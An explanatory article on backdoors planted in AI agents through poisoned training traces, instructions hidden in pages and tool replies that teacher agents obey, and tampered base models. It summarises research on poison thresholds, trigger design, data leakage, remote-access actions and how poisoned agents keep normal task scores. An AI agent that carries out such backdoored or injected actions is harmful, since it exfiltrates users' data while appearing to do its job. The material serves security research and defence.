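# Backdoors in the AI agent supply chain: poisoned traces, planted web instructions and tampered base models

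## How agents are trained and where an attacker can reach them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It reads an observation, such as a web page or the output of a software tool, chooses an action, such as a click or a call to another tool, and then reads the result. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and fill in forms. A backdoor in an agent is a learned rule that makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears in what it reads, and act normally otherwise. The trigger can be an ordinary-looking phrase, and the attacker chooses the malicious action, such as sending a customer's address to an outside server. Developers usually build agents from parts that other people made, so an attacker can plant the rule before anyone deploys the agent.

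Backdoors are older than agents. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in *BadNets*, trained a traffic-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it, but classified clean signs correctly. By 2019 Turner, Tsipras and Madry had shown that the poisoned training images could carry correct labels, so that a person checking the dataset would see little wrong. In 2020 Kurita, Michel and Neubig moved the attack to pretrained language models. They tampered with the weights so that a rare keyword could flip the verdict of a sentiment, toxicity or spam classifier even after somebody else had trained the model further. The worst outcome in these studies is a wrong label. Research on agents picked up in 2024 with attacks such as *BadAgent* by Wang and colleagues. These backdoors trigger actions instead, which can do a good deal of damage when the agent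 is logged in as a customer.

### From a downloaded model to a shopping agent

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes an agent as a policy π, a function that takes an observation *o* and returns a probability for each possible action *a*. When the policy is a language model with weights θ, it is written π<sub>θ</sub>, and training the agent means changing θ. In the paper's experiments, the web agent's observation includes the user's goal, the address of the current page, the open tabs, the actions so far, and the page's accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page like those screen readers use. The model receives all of this as one text input, with the user's request next to whatever a stranger wrote on the page. Some of the page text may be invisible to a person viewing the page in a browser.

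A retailer that wants an agent to find products, place orders and handle returns is unlikely to train a language model from scratch. It starts from the weights of an existing model, called the base model, which a small team usually downloads for free. A few model families dominate the downloads. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. Many developers have built their own models on top of Qwen, so they all rely on one company's files. Alibaba claims there are more than 300,000 such models, while Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights, counted 151,448 on its own site, according to Constellation Research.

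Commercial products also start from open weights. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, built its Composer 2 model on the open weights of Kimi K2.5, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) criticized the company for not disclosing this from the start. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the successor, Composer 2.5, also started from open Kimi weights, which Cursor trained further on a large body of code and then with reinforcement learning in a simulated agent setting. Neither account suggests that anything is wrong with the Kimi weights, but customers can't check who made a product's base model if they don't know which model it is.

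The retailer then needs traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one task. For someone buying a kettle, it might pair the shop's front page with typing a word into the search box, the results page with a click on one of the kettles, and so on until the order goes through. There are several ways to get traces:

- buy them from a data vendor
- download a public collection, such as NNetNav-WA, which holds about 45,000 observation–action pairs from web browsing
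- pay people to carry out tasks while software records them
- send a stronger agent, the teacher, to do the tasks and keep its recordings, which then train a cheaper student.

Fine-tuning, the further training of the base model on this smaller and more specific dataset, turns the traces into behaviour. The simplest method is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. For each recorded pair, the training procedure nudges the weights so that the model gives the recorded action a higher probability when it sees that observation. In symbols, it minimises

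$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i).$$

That sum does not depend on whether the action was honest or good for the customer. If a few hundred of the pairs show an agent mailing out personal data after reading a certain phrase, the procedure fits them the same way it fits the pairs about kettles.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The reward usually depends only on the outcome, such as whether the agent ordered the right kettle. Many developers use imitation first and then reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues mostly study imitation, with one experiment on reinforcement learning.

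### Where the attacker gets in

Every step on the retailer's path depends on outsiders, and Boisvert and colleagues define three threat models accordingly.

In direct trace poisoning, the attacker sells or uploads training traces in which some observations contain the trigger and a malicious action follows. In environment poisoning, the attacker controls a website or tool that the teacher uses and plants instructions there. The teacher follows them, and the recording of its actions becomes the poisoned trace, so the attacker never needs access to the dataset. With a backdoored base model, the attacker publishes a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that already contains the rule, and relies on the rule surviving the retailer's training on clean data.

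The names are safer to use than the paper's numbers, which differ between versions. The first version lists environment poisoning second and the backdoored base model third, and the revision that Boisvert and colleagues presented at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026 swaps the two.

The assumed attacker knows little more than that the developer will fine-tune on traces. They don't know the exact training settings, the rest of the dataset or where the agent will be deployed. The agent must remain good at its job, or the developer will discard it. The trigger and the malicious action must also both look innocent enough to get past a guardrail model, a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or training samples as safe or unsafe.

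A planted rule has no effect until the deployed agent encounters the trigger, so the attacker also needs a way to put the trigger in the agent's input, or a trigger that occurs naturally. Inserting a trigger is probably easy with a shopping agent, since any seller on a marketplace can write a product description, but it could be hard with an agent that reads only a company's internal records.

### What makes it a backdoor

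Write *t* for the trigger, π<sup>⋆</sup> for the normal policy and π<sup>†</sup> for the malicious one. After fine-tuning has produced the final weights θ′, a backdoored agent follows

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \in o, \\ \pi^{\star}(o) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The two cases describe how a single policy, with one set of weights, behaves on two kinds of input, so there is no separate piece of malicious code for an engineer to find and delete. The formula is idealized, since a real backdoor fires with some probability when the trigger is present and may occasionally fire without it.

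Prompt injection can produce the same malicious action without changing the model's weights. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If that content is removed, the agent's next task is unaffected. Poisoned memory works similarly, but its effects can last across tasks. Many agents store notes from earlier tasks or look things up in a document collection, and an attacker who adds a false entry can influence every task that retrieves it until someone removes it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, surveying attacks that involve a change to the model's parameters and excluding those that work solely through prompts, examples or retrieved content.

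This difference affects how to defend an agent. Cleaning up a web page or a memory store doesn't remove a backdoor, which is copied along with the weights and can be triggered again. An injected text has to contain an instruction, which a filter can look for, but a trigger can be an ordinary sentence because the instruction is already in the weights.

Environment poisoning somewhat blurs the distinction between prompt injection and backdoors. The attacker uses prompt injection on the teacher to create a backdoor in the student, and in the experiments of Boisvert and colleagues the injected text also serves as the student's trigger. To check whether the student had a backdoor or was just vulnerable to prompt injection, they showed it the same text before fine-tuning. It performed the malicious action in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. After fine-tuning on the poisoned traces,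 it did so in 100% and about 92%. The training therefore did change the weights in the attacker's favour, but it amplified an existing weakness, especially on the web tasks.

Other researchers use "backdoor" more loosely, which makes results hard to compare. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, split an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use, and run seven known attacks, each of which tampers with only one stage. Their main observation is that the agent writes its plan, the retrieved documents and the tool's reply back into its context at every step, so a trigger that enters through memory at one step can shape the plan at the next and the tool call after that. The effect is clearest in a driving agent, because each bad decision also changes the situation the next decision has to deal with.

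Six of the seven attacks also ran on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose weights the researchers could not have altered. Those six runs are prompt injection or memory poisoning under the narrower definition, but they show how far an attacker can get without touching the language model. On two small GPT models, the attacks succeeded on average 44% of the time through planning, 78% through memory and 60% through tools. The abstract presents these figures as rates of "trigger persistence", but they are exactly the averages of the attack success rates that the paper lists task by task, and they do not directly measure how long a trigger lasted.

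These figures are also only a rough ranking of the three channels. The planning figure rests on a single attack, and the averages leave out the web-browsing tasks, where success ranged from 0% to nearly 99% depending on the model and the attack. For the DeepSeek models, attacks through tools succeeded slightly more often than attacks through memory (42% against 39%).

### Test beds and measures

Most of the evidence on backdoors planted through the training pipeline comes from two benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. The retail part has 115 test tasks and the airline part has 50. The retail tasks are set in a shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. There is no partial credit, and the agent passes a task only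 if the database ends up in the one correct state and its messages contain the information the customer needed.

This is fast and objective, but it doesn't measure how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. An agent that copied the customer's details to an outside server and then handled the return properly would also pass, because the shop's database would end up exactly as the task requires.

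*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests web navigation with 812 tasks on working copies of four kinds of site: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system. Researchers can run these sites on their own machines and reset them after each attempt. The agent clicks, types, scrolls and switches tabs. A program then compares its answer with a reference or checks whether the site's stored data changed as intended. Boisvert and colleagues use WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks that *WebATLAS* (2025) describes as quality-controlled.

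Errors in the tests add some noise to scores on both benchmarks. *WebArena Verified* reports auditing all 812 tasks and making repairs that cut correct answers marked as failures by about 11% for the agent it tried. *𝜏³-Bench*, released in 2026 by Sierra, the company behind τ-Bench, also corrected incorrect expected actions.

Researchers report two numbers from these test beds:

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks with the trigger present in which the agent performs the malicious action.
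- The task success rate (TSR) is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly.

An attacker wants both ASR and TSR to be high. ASR measures the first case of the formula above. TSR measures the second only indirectly, because an agent could leak data without a trigger and still finish its tasks. Testing the second case properly requires also measuring the share of trigger-free tasks in which the malicious action occurs.

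TSR also means little without a baseline. Sierra says that frontier models routinely pass 80% on τ-Bench's retail and airline tasks, and *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reached 80.4% on the 179 WebArena tasks on which people had scored 78.2%. The agents in the backdoor experiments are mostly small models and score far lower. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the main models, solved 22.6% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning and 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean traces, with an uncertainty of two to three points either way. A developer who knew only the score before fine-tuning would be pleased with a poisoned agent that scored 35%. That score is slightly disappointing compared with the clean agent's 41.7%, but a developer who bought poisoned traces has no clean agent to compare it with.

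## Poisoned interaction traces

Anyone who buys or downloads traces has to trust the people who recorded them, and in direct trace poisoning, the attacker is one of those people.

### One altered step

Boisvert and colleagues give an example from their customer-service experiments. A shopper asks the help desk to check an address. The agent looks up the account, and the shop's database returns a customer's name, address, payment methods and past orders. The attacker has added a trigger to this reply, an extra field that reads like the privacy boilerplate companies attach to personal records. In a clean trace the agent would carry on with the request, but here it first sends the customer's details to an outside server. It then returns to the shopper's requests, swaps a jigsaw puzzle in one of the orders for an easier one, refunds the $7.98 difference and asks whether the shopper needs anything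 else.

A developer who discards failed traces would keep this one, because the order ends up as it should. A person reading the trace closely might catch it, because in the printed example the returned record belongs to a different customer from the one asking for help. That mismatch may be a mistake in the example rather than a flaw in the whole dataset.

In the web experiments, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned single steps instead of whole conversations. They copied observation–action pairs from the public NNetNav-WA collection, added a hidden passage of ordinary prose to the page in each copy, and replaced the recorded action with a call that sends the user's goal to a remote server.

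Since they altered copies, the honest originals presumably stayed in the dataset, which makes the rule easier to learn. Let *o* be the original page, *a* the honest action, *t* the trigger and *a*<sup>†</sup> the malicious action. An original and its poisoned copy together add two terms to the training loss:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(a^\dagger \mid o + t).$$

Without the trigger, the two pages are identical but have different correct actions. A model that ignores the trigger therefore has a minimum total loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, which it reaches by giving each action a probability of one half. Reducing the loss below this value requires making the action depend on *t*, and a model that does so can bring both terms close to zero.

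According to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned agents on poisoned traces for *BadAgent* in 2024, with triggers in either the user's request or a tool's output. The malicious actions included stealing secrets and corrupting files, and a small number of poisoned traces was often enough to plant a backdoor. *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) added triggers in the agent's own intermediate reasoning. It also showed, on shopping and tool-use tasks, that a poisoned agent could take a malicious step along the way and still give the final answer the user expected.

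Researchers already knew that an agent could complete its task and act against its user in the same session. Boisvert and colleagues' main contribution on direct trace poisoning is to measure how few poisoned traces the attack needs and under what conditions it fails.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to get traces into the dataset. How hard this is depends on where the developer gets them, and there is little evidence on that. Researchers do reuse each other's traces. Boisvert and colleagues used three existing collections in a single project: NNetNav-WA to train web agents, 10,000 traces from Go-Browse to calibrate a detector, and several thousand tool-calling examples that the company Glaive AI had posted on Hugging Face. Syros and colleagues downloaded a public collection of about 15,000 coding tasks but had their own teacher solve them, so no outsider wrote the recorded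 actions.

Companies may rely more on contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from contractors and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though the feasibility of doing so is less well studied than that of poisoning web text. If forty contractors each recorded an equal share of 4,000 customer-service traces, a single contractor would supply 100, enough to plant a backdoor in one of the agents below.

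The attacker also has to know the format of the agent's observations and which actions the agent can take. If the poisoned traces contain an action that the agent's software can't parse, the agent learns to issue a command that fails. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this information is usually public, because common agent frameworks publish their observation formats and action lists.

Syros and colleagues found that a backdoor works less often, but still often works, when the attacker gets the format slightly wrong. They tested coding agents, in which a program called a harness shows the model its tools and carries out its tool calls. They recorded their traces in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and then ran the same two poisoned models in other harnesses. ASR was 97% and 91% in Claude Code. It fell to 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source harness with a similar tool for running commands,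 and to 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which expects the model to write commands in a different form.

The attack also requires an agent that can take a harmful action. The NNetNav web agent could click, type and open pages, but it couldn't send data directly to an outside service, so Boisvert and colleagues added an API call to its list of actions. The help-desk agent also had a tool for posting data to a web address. The researchers justify this setup by arguing that real agents increasingly have such connections. They suggest that where a company blocks these connections, an attacker could pursue another goal, such as changing permissions, deleting records or emailing data through an approved account. These alternatives are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. Coding agents need no such addition because they already run commands on the user's machine.

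Finally, the trigger has to reach the deployed agent, which is easy on the open web. In the coding experiments, the researchers placed the trigger in open-source repositories, where the agent could come across it while working on an ordinary request. The help-desk case is harder for the attacker because the trigger sits in a reply from the shop's own database. An outsider who can add fields to a company's customer records may already be able to steal them without a backdoor. The attacker would do better to put the trigger in a field that customers fill in themselves, or to use boilerplate that the company is likely to use anyway.

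### How many traces it takes

To build the customer-service dataset, Boisvert and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 500 τ-Bench retail tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They kept the successful attempts, about 4,000 traces. They mixed in different numbers of poisoned traces, fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the result, and tested them on the 115 retail tasks they had held back.

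With 40 poisoned traces, the triggered agent never leaked anything. With 80, it leaked information 1.02% of the time, and with 100, it did so 97.13% of the time.

On the web, 225 poisoned pairs among roughly 45,000 was the smallest number with any effect, and 454 gave an ASR of 99.1%.

The threshold is sharp, but its exact position is uncertain. The margins of error that Boisvert and colleagues report for the retail task scores match what chance alone would produce in 345 attempts (115 tasks tried three times each). They don't include variation between training runs, and a model trained on the same data in a different order might need 70 poisoned traces or 130. In their own experiments, Souly and colleagues saw the most variation between runs near the threshold, so they repeated those runs more often.

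Being below the threshold isn't very reassuring either. An agent trained on 80 poisoned traces passes nearly every test for this backdoor, even if the tester knows the trigger, and 20 more traces in the next delivery of data might be enough to complete the backdoor.

### Number or share

Collecting more honest data is a defence if the attacker needs to poison 2.5% of the dataset. But if 100 poisoned traces are enough however large the dataset is, collecting more data only gives the attacker more places to insert them.

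The experiments of Boisvert and colleagues can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, because on each benchmark they added poison to a fixed set of clean data, so both rose together. Souly and colleagues varied the two independently. In their largest experiment, they trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

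Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the retailer's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples that they needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples:

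$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

Solving this for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000, so the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so extrapolating this one to much larger datasets would be unwise. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German. Exceeding 80% ASR took between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

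A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so a model can predict them equally well whether or not it has learned to behave differently when the trigger appears. Adding clean data spaces the poisoned examples further apart but does little to make the model forget them.

Training settings matter more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned samples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. Poisoned samples worked best when they were spread throughout training, and much less well when they all came at the beginning, followed only by clean data. An attacker who only supplies data controls neither the learning rate nor the data order, but most developers shuffle their data, which helps the attacker by spreading out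 the poisoned samples.

Agents may follow the same pattern. The web dataset was about eleven times the size of the retail one, but the number of poisoned samples at which an effect first appeared was only about three times as high (225 against 80), so their share of the data fell from 2% to 0.5%. Boisvert and colleagues also went through the retail data five times and the web data twice, so by the end of training the agent would have seen a poisoned example about 400 times in the first case and 450 in the second. This near match could easily be a coincidence, since the tasks and batch sizes differed and the researchers didn't always keep the weights from the final pass. Still, it fits a rule based on the number of poisoned examples better than one based on their share of the data.

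For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues left open whether this holds for agents, and whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples. Recent work on coding agents suggests that such behaviour can need many more.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus a varying number of poisoned ones. Both are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. The trigger appeared in a tool's output, and the malicious action wiped the working folder, set up a leak of every command the user typed, or opened the machine to remote access. The researchers tested each model on held-out tasks from the same collection and then on five widely used GitHub repositories absent from its training data.

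On the unfamiliar repositories, the attack failed completely at poison rates of up to 10%, or about 240 traces. At 25%, or 600 traces, it succeeded 33–63% of the time, depending on the model and the malicious action. At 50%, it succeeded 84–95% of the time. On held-out tasks from the familiar collection, a 25% rate was enough for the attack to succeed at least 86% of the time.

These rates sound higher than they are, because Syros and colleagues count poisoned traces relative to the clean set and also add a clean twin for each poisoned trace. If ρ is their poison rate, the poisoned share of everything the model trains on is

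$$\frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho},$$

which comes to about 17% at a rate of 25%, and 25% at a rate of 50%. That is still a lot. It's affordable in the setting that Syros and colleagues have in mind, where the attacker does the training and publishes the finished checkpoint. A contractor who records one trace in forty could not supply it, but a vendor who sells the developer an entire dataset could.

Why did Boisvert and colleagues need so much less? One difference is that their test tasks come from the same shop, with the same tools, as the training tasks. They also tried the poisoned retail agents on τ-Bench's airline tasks, which have a different database and different policies, and there the results look more like the coding ones:

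| Poison rate | 3B model, retail ASR | 3B model, airline ASR | 7B model, retail ASR | 7B model, airline ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.0% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 82.1% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 36.8% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

At a 25% poison rate, the smaller model leaks data in almost every retail task but only about a third of airline tasks. It seems to have learned to respond partly to the trigger and partly to the setting. A near-perfect ASR on familiar tasks therefore overstates what an attacker can expect without knowing where the developer will deploy the agent. The larger model is more worrying because 200 poisoned retail traces were enough to make it leak data in four out of five airline tasks.

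This can't be the whole explanation, because Syros and colleagues had trouble at low doses even on familiar tasks. They also trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights, whereas Boisvert and colleagues updated all of the weights. When Syros and colleagues removed the passages in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the trigger and the malicious action, ASR on unfamiliar repositories fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger. The larger model still misbehaved in 61% of familiar tasks, so it had learned some of the malicious behavior but didn't carry it over to unfamiliar repositories.

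Syros and colleagues present these figures as a comparison with *BadAgent*, whose poisoned traces contained no such reasoning. They adapted it to newer models, and the original agents were simpler, so the comparison doesn't show that the 2024 results were wrong. It does suggest that those results don't apply directly to current reasoning models. The need for explicit reasoning also helps developers who read the data, because a trace in which the agent openly discusses a trigger is much easier to spot than one with an extra tool call.

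No one has yet established whether poisoning a coding agent depends on the number of poisoned traces or on their share of the training data. Syros and colleagues used the same 2,400 clean traces throughout, so an attacker facing a dataset ten times as large might need 600 poisoned traces if only the number matters, 6,000 if only the share matters, or something in between.

Microsoft, which employs several of the *Kerkoporta* researchers, treats the danger as practical. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on its security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. A poisoned dataset leads to a poisoned checkpoint when somebody trains a model on it and shares the result.

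### Larger models

The 3B model also stood out when Boisvert and colleagues varied only model size, using 200 poisoned traces each time. Its attack success rate on retail tasks was 47%, compared with over 99% for the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of the same model.

The result shows that a developer can't avoid the problem by moving to a somewhat bigger model, but it doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable. The 3B model needed more poisoned traces than the others, but it caught up once it had them. The other three models all scored 99%, so we can't tell whether the 32B model would have needed 100 poisoned traces, or 50, or 20.

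Other evidence on size is mixed. Syros and colleagues saw no consistent difference between their 4B and 9B models. Li and colleagues ran a range of fine-tuning attacks under uniform conditions and report that success depends heavily on the particular model and does not rise steadily with size. The four models in Boisvert and colleagues' size comparison are all from the Qwen 2.5 family, so the threshold might differ in other families.

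### The choice of trigger and action

In the web experiments, models learned a trigger written in ordinary prose more easily than an odd string of characters, although one might expect the reverse. Prose should also be harder for a filter to notice, so attackers may not have to trade ease of learning against stealth. At a 5% poison rate, a 100-token passage about making websites accessible gave an ASR of 98.2%, while a string of the same length that looked like session identifiers gave 8.4%. With five times as much poison, the random string reached 59%.

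Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the random string's lack of natural linguistic patterns. That may be right, but other studies have used arbitrary triggers with great success. Syros and colleagues used a made-up keyword, and Souly and colleagues used three Latin-sounding words in their fine-tuning experiments that no user would type by accident. Alternatively, the random string may not stand out because web pages are already full of codes, addresses and identification numbers, whereas a paragraph on accessibility in the middle of a shop's order page does. The experiment compared only one passage with one kind of random string, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct. Either way, developers can't rely on backdoor triggers looking strange.

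Trigger length had no clear effect. At the lower poison rate, cutting the prose passage from 500 tokens to 100 raised ASR from 90.9% to 98.2%, while at the higher rate both lengths worked nearly every time.

The choice of malicious action mattered more. Boisvert and colleagues trained one web agent to go to an attacker's website when it saw the trigger, instead of leaking the user's goal. ASR dropped to 69% and TSR to 5%. An agent can leak data in a single step and then return to its task, but one that has gone to another website is unlikely to finish what the user asked for. The sample instructions in the paper also strictly forbid the web agent to open addresses outside an approved list. If the redirected agent had the same instructions, the backdoor made it break that rule about two times in three.

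They conclude that redirection is less stealthy, which is true once the agent is in use but matters less before then. The 5% presumably comes from runs with the trigger on the page, since that is when the agent leaves its task. A developer testing the agent on clean pages would see a normal score, so customers would be the first to notice the problem.

### How well a poisoned agent hides

Boisvert and colleagues write that the task scores of poisoned models "consistently match clean baselines". The retail results are less flattering when the baseline is an agent trained on the clean traces alone:

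| Training data | 3B model, TSR | 7B model, TSR |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 9.0% | 22.6% |
| Clean traces only | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| 5% poison rate | 33.0% | 35.4% |
| 25% poison rate | 34.5% | 36.5% |
| 50% poison rate | 29.6% | 39.1% |

The clean 7B agent scored 6.3 points higher than the one with 5% poison, a gap of less than twice its standard error. If the two agents were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve, so it is weak evidence on its own. But all six poisoned agents scored below their clean counterpart, so poisoning more likely than not lowers scores by a few points. The 14B and 32B models have no clean comparison, so the effect of poisoning on their scores is unknown.

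The web results are consistent with this. At a 5% poison rate, the agent that mostly failed to learn the random trigger completed 21.6% of its tasks, while the agent that learned the prose trigger of the same length completed 14.1%. Both trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the second agent's lower completion rate may well come from having the backdoor, or from using it during the test.

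For coding agents, the effect of the poison is harder to isolate. After poisoned fine-tuning, the 4B model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, and the 9B model's fell from 54.3% to 47.4%. Syros and colleagues attribute the loss to the attack, but they compare against the original models rather than models fine-tuned on clean traces. They also cite a finding that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowers scores by about five points, so most of the drop could have happened without any poison. Much of the drop also came from agents running out of time, possibly because they had learned the teacher's habit of reasoning at length. A short round of reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss.

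A backdoor could also be discovered if it fired without its trigger, but in the main experiment by Syros and colleagues, this happened in only one of the reported configurations. The 9B model trained to open the machine to remote access did so in 5% of trials without the trigger, and every case was in the same repository.

Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. One of their poisoned Llama models complied with 96% of harmful requests when the real trigger followed, 7% when a lookalike phrase did, and none when there was no trigger. The lookalike rate is low for a trigger made of invented Latin, but accidental activation could be a bigger problem for an attacker whose trigger resembles everyday privacy boilerplate, because a help desk handles such text all day and a few leaks might show up in the company's network logs. Boisvert and colleagues don't list a trigger-free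 or lookalike rate in their results, so it's unclear how often their agents would leak data without the real trigger.

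## Instructions planted in the pages and tools that a teacher agent visits

A developer who distrusts data vendors can use a teacher agent to collect the traces, so that no outsider records them. But outsiders still write many of the pages and tool replies that the teacher reads, and any of these can contain the planted instruction that environment poisoning relies on.

The attacker no longer has to get a file into the dataset, but the attack has more ways to fail. For it to work:

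- the teacher has to visit the page or call the tool
- the teacher has to obey the instruction
- the trace has to survive the developer's quality filter
- enough such traces have to end up in the dataset (about 100 retail traces or 454 web pairs in the direct-poisoning experiments)
- the deployed student has to meet the trigger again.

The chances multiply, so a single low one can make the whole attack unlikely to succeed. The attack also needs an automated collector, because people who record tasks for pay don't see text hidden in a page's code and would probably ignore a visible notice addressed to AI agents.

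Boisvert and colleagues write the page that the teacher sees as

$$o^\dagger = (o, t, j),$$

where *o* is the ordinary content, *t* the trigger and *j* the injected instruction. The attacker chooses *j* so that the teacher very probably responds with the malicious action *a*<sup>†</sup>, and the student later trains on *o*<sup>†</sup> and *a*<sup>†</sup> as a pair. In principle *j* has done its job once the teacher has obeyed, and *t* alone could set off the student from then on.

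### How a teacher finds its own tasks

For the web experiments, Boisvert and colleagues collected traces with *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a method for training browser agents without human demonstrations. Earlier methods had a language model invent tasks for a website and then attempt them. Because the model hasn't explored the site, it may invent a task that nobody can complete, such as deleting a forum post that the user has no right to delete, and it will miss anything that the front page doesn't show. In *NNetNav*, the agent browses first, and a model then infers what task the browsing could have served.

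1. An explorer receives a description of an imaginary user and starts clicking and typing, without a set task.
2. After each action, a summariser describes in a few words how the page changed.
3. After every four actions, up to a limit of 40, a labeller reads the summaries and writes an instruction that would explain the actions so far.
4. A judge compares the instruction with the summaries and gives a score of one or zero. A zero ends the episode. After a one, the software stores the steps so far as a demonstration and the explorer carries on.
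5. The model then goes back over each stored page and chooses a new action, this time knowing the instruction. The new action replaces the explorer's original one.

Murty and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B for all of these roles, with different prompts. They had it attempt each instruction two more times and kept the best attempt. They collected 10,272 demonstrations, or about 100,000 steps, from 20 websites. Five were the self-hosted WebArena sites and 15 were live sites, including Amazon, GitHub and BBC News.

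The method is attractive because it needs no human labour and works fairly well. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller student model, completed 1% of WebArena tasks before training on the WebArena demonstrations and 16.3% afterwards.

The judge is unlikely to catch a poisoned trace, because it reads summaries of page changes, not the pages themselves. Sending data to an outside server doesn't change the page, so there is little to summarise, and the agent can still reach its goal. The retail filter has the same weakness, since it checks only the final result. Both filters could still remove poisoned traces by accident, if the planted instruction confuses the teacher so much that it fails the task or wanders aimlessly.

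The last step of the method matters more than the filter. An explorer has no user goal, so if a page tells it to leak the user's goal, it has nothing real to send. The model does have a goal when it rereads the page, and the dataset keeps only the action it chooses then. If a teacher follows the injected instruction while exploring but ignores it on the second reading, the resulting sample is clean.

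Stored demonstrations also overlap. If an episode passes every check up to step 40, the page from step two appears in all ten of its demonstrations, each time with a different instruction. One visit can produce up to ten poisoned samples, so an attacker may need far fewer visits than poisoned samples.

### Two poisoned collections

In the retail experiment, Boisvert and colleagues assumed the attacker controls one of the help desk's tools. The tool's reply included an instruction, disguised as a compliance rule, to pass the customer's details to a logging tool before continuing. The final dataset had 4,000 samples, 200 of them poisoned. After training on it, the 7B student performed the malicious action in every triggered task.

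In the web experiment, the attacker controlled part of a page and placed a notice for AI agents in a hidden element. The notice claimed that the content would stay unavailable until the agents registered the user's goal with an outside service. Of the 54,000 samples, 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned, and the attack success rate was 91.65%.

Neither student's task score would worry a developer. The retail student completed 43.8% of its tasks, two points more than the agent trained on clean traces and eight more than the agent trained on traces with the same share of directly planted poison. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error. The eight-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, and one reason for it may be that a teacher's own traces are more coherent than edited ones. The web student completed 16.3% of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks, the same rate that Murty and colleagues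 reported for a clean student on all 812 WebArena tasks. Because the two sets of tasks differ, the match is only rough evidence that the poisoning didn't lower the student's score.

In these experiments, Boisvert and colleagues inserted the injections themselves with DoomArena, a framework for testing agents under attack, so they controlled how often the teacher encountered one. Their results show that a student learns from a teacher's bad behaviour once enough of it is in the dataset. They don't show how likely that much bad behaviour is to get into the dataset when an attacker has to wait for the teacher to encounter a planted instruction. The web teacher was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model that is much more vulnerable to injections than the best models of late 2026.

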